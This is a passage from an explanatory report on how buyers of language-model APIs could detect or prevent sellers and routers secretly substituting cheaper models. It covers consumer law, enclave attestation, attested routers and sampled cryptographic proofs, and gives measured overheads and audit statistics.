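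The nearest EU rule is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Article 6 covers, among other things, false or deceptive information about a product's main characteristics, and Article 7 covers omitting material information. Both apply only if the practice is likely to make the average consumer take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. Someone who subscribes to a chat app for one model and is given a cheaper one without being told would have a good argument under either article. The argument would be weak if the app had clearly explained the fallback before the sale and marked each switch.

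The directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession, which excludes most API customers. Businesses must rely on a separate 2006 directive on misleading advertising, or on their contracts.

These rules are general, and applying them to a language model requires arguing that they fit. More specific rules would help, but Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of frameworks and regulations with their own list of security goals and found that none covers service integrity from the customer's side.

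The FTC can demand a company's internal records. With routing logs, it could quickly establish which model answered each request, whereas an outside tester can only infer this from thousands of probes. This power is of little use against an anonymous relay abroad.

### Proving which model ran

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The processor can sign a report on the software running there, a process known as remote attestation. Cai and colleagues describe how a host could use it to prove which model it runs:

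1. The host starts a virtual machine inside a protected area of the main processor, using technology from Intel or AMD. NVIDIA's equivalent protects the data on the graphics processor and the channel between the two.
2. As the virtual machine starts, the processor calculates a hash of the core of the operating system and its startup files. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in the input changes. One of the startup programs checks the disk, which extends the protection to the software that runs the model.
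3. That software calculates a hash of the model's weights and confirms that the same model name always goes with the same hash.
4. The software also creates a cryptographic key that identifies it, so that customers can tell whether they have reached the enclave.
5. The customer checks the signature on the processor's report, compares the hash with that of the published software, and sends prompts over a connection secured with the enclave's key.

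The software has to be open source, because otherwise nobody could tell what code its hash stands for. The weights can stay secret. Anyone can calculate the correct hash of an open model's weights, but a closed model's hash shows only that the weights behind the name haven't changed. Even so, an auditor could run a fingerprint test once and repeat it only when the hash changes.

Cai and colleagues measured the cost with Llama-3-8B on one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor.

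| Measurement | Simultaneous requests | Without TEE | With TEE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | +9% |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | +16% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | −15% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | −3% |

A busy host would care most about the last row, since it serves many customers at once and charges by the token. It would need about 3% more hardware to make up for the loss.

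Other measurements broadly agree. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found losses of 4–8% on the H100, and the losses shrank as batches and inputs grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the newer H200 and attributes the overhead to extra copying between protected and ordinary memory.

The software setup can matter more than the chip. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a performance loss of 1–3% on the B200 with careful configuration and 30–40% with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, so the lower figure deserves a little caution. They also identify a further loss that grows with encrypted traffic between graphics processors. Cai and colleagues used a small model on one processor, so their figures exclude this loss, which could be considerable for the largest models.

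Larger models may also lose some capacity. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that the larger of two models could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when the protection was on.

An attestation report covers one machine, but a host may have hundreds. A seller could publish a genuine report from one enclave and send most requests to ordinary machines that run a cheaper model. Customers can prevent this if their software checks the enclave's key on every connection, but only reading the report on a website gives them very little protection.

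Customers also have to trust the chip makers. Researchers have broken some earlier enclaves by exploiting processor flaws, and a host has physical access to its own machines.

### Attesting the router

A customer who buys through a router can't check the host's key directly, because the customer's encrypted connection ends at the router. The router decrypts the request and forwards it to the host over a second connection, so it can change anything in the request, including the model's name. If it changed Opus to GLM-4.7, an attested host would correctly report that it had run GLM-4.7, but the customer would never see the report.

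*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a design that puts the part of the router that handles text inside an enclave. AEGIS is mainly meant to stop routers from stealing passwords or tampering with the commands that AI agents run, but it also protects the model's name.

The operator publishes the enclave's source code and records a signed description of it in a public log. The customer, or a coding agent working for them, reads the code, rebuilds it and keeps the hash of the build. At the start of each session, a small program on the customer's computer sends the enclave a random number. The enclave returns a signed report containing that number, the hash of the code it is running and a value identifying the connection's certificate. The customer's program sends the prompt only if all of these are correct.

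The enclave then queries the operator's ordinary computer for the account to use. It looks up the destination in its own fixed list, so the operator can't supply a different address, and it forwards the request unchanged. Xie and colleagues tested this by giving the operator's computer a different model name from the one in the request. The enclave still sent the original request.

AEGIS adds about 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, compared with 3.7 for the same relay without an enclave. A 4-megabyte request takes an extra 183 milliseconds. Both delays are small next to a model call of about a second.

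The enclave's own relay code is 851 lines long, so a customer could realistically review it. When Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in a test version, Claude Code found all ten and OpenAI's Codex found eight. One of the two that Codex missed let the operator control the model's name, which would help a router substitute one model for another.

AEGIS proves that a request for Opus left the router intact, but not that Opus answered it, because Xie and colleagues assume that the next company is honest. The operator still chooses the account and the provider from the approved list. One of the three services in the prototype is OpenRouter, itself a router, so the customer may have to trust another intermediary. Every router and host in the chain would need attestation to prove that Opus answered, which Xie and colleagues leave to future work.

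The design also prevents an AEGIS router from translating a request into another developer's format or rewriting it to fall back to a different model.

### Proving a sample of requests

Cryptographers can prove that a computer carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret data it used. Such proofs are too slow to produce for every request to a large language model. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, reduce the computation needed by having the seller prove only a small random sample of requests.

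The seller first publishes a hash of the full-precision model, which commits it to those weights without revealing them. For every answer, it stores the scores used to choose each token and sends the customer a hash of them. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and asks for proof only after receiving the answers, when the seller can no longer change the stored scores.

The seller then recalculates the answer with the committed model. To keep rounding differences from changing the text, the recalculation follows the tokens in the original answer. At each token, the proof compares the two sets of probabilities using the total variation distance:

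$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - p_i^*|$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the stored scores give token $i$, and $p_i^*$ is the probability the committed model gives it. If the stored scores give two tokens probabilities of 73% and 27%, and the committed model gives them 60% and 40%, the distance is 0.13.

Answers from an honest seller rarely contain such large distances. When Guo and colleagues ran Llama-3-70B at 16 bits, the distance exceeded 0.1 for 0.017% of tokens, compared with 1.7% for an 8-bit copy and 11% for the smaller Llama-3-8B. The test flags an answer that contains too many of these tokens. Auditing one answer exposed a smaller model 42–99% of the time, but an 8-bit copy only 1.3–10.3% of the time.

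If a seller cheats on 10% of requests and the test catches 1% of the bad answers, the number of audits needed for a 95% chance of at least one flag is

$$N = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.1 \times 0.01)} \approx 3{,}000$$

To protect honest sellers, Guo and colleagues reject a seller only at the fourth flag in 3,000 audits. One day of 3,000 audits would catch this seller only about 35% of the time, but a month of such days almost certainly would. The test detects a smaller model much more easily. Even if the seller used one for only 1% of requests, 3,000 audits would produce about 13 flags at the lowest detection rate Guo and colleagues measured. Most text tests would need an impractical number of requests to detect so small a share.

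The test is estimated to flag fewer than one honest answer in 100,000. This figure is extrapolated from only a few thousand honest answers, all of which passed.

Storing the scores reduces a server's output by 0.3–1.0%. Each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, so 3,000 proofs take as long as 1.2 to 2.7 million ordinary answers. That is less than 0.3% of the workload for a service with a billion requests a day, but a host with a million requests a day would spend longer on the proofs than on answering requests. The proofs run on ordinary processors rather than graphics processors, so these times don't translate directly into costs.

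Guo and colleagues say their method doesn't rely on trusted hardware, but their prototype produced its proofs inside an Intel enclave. A purely mathematical proof would remove the need to trust Intel, but it would take much more computation.

IMMACULATE also works only if the seller can't recognise an auditor in advance. Each request for proof shows the seller which account made it, so auditors need a steady supply of new accounts or the help of real customers. For a closed model, the proof shows that the seller used the weights it committed to, which might not be the weights the customer expects. A reseller without the weights can't produce a proof and would have to pass on the developer's.

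### Why a seller might decline

Zhou and colleagues found that customers can't adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider without that provider's cooperation. A provider that profits from substitution won't cooperate.

Honest sellers also have reasons to refuse to provide such proof. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) for graphics processors require particular NVIDIA chips, and Guo and colleagues point out that companies using other hardware, such as Google's own chips, would need a costly redesign. A host would have to publish the software that runs its models, which may be its main advantage in speed or price. Every update would change the software's hash, and customers would have to check the new version. The host would also be unable to lower the model's numerical precision at busy times without being noticed.

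Whether a seller should offer proof depends on how much customers will pay for it. In the earlier example of adverse selection, good hosts lost money because buyers couldn't identify them. If attestation added 3% overhead, their cost would rise from $1.00 to $1.03 per million tokens, but buyers who could verify the model would pay up to $1.20, so these hosts would make a profit. If most buyers never check the attestation report and pick the lowest price, attestation only raises the host's costs.
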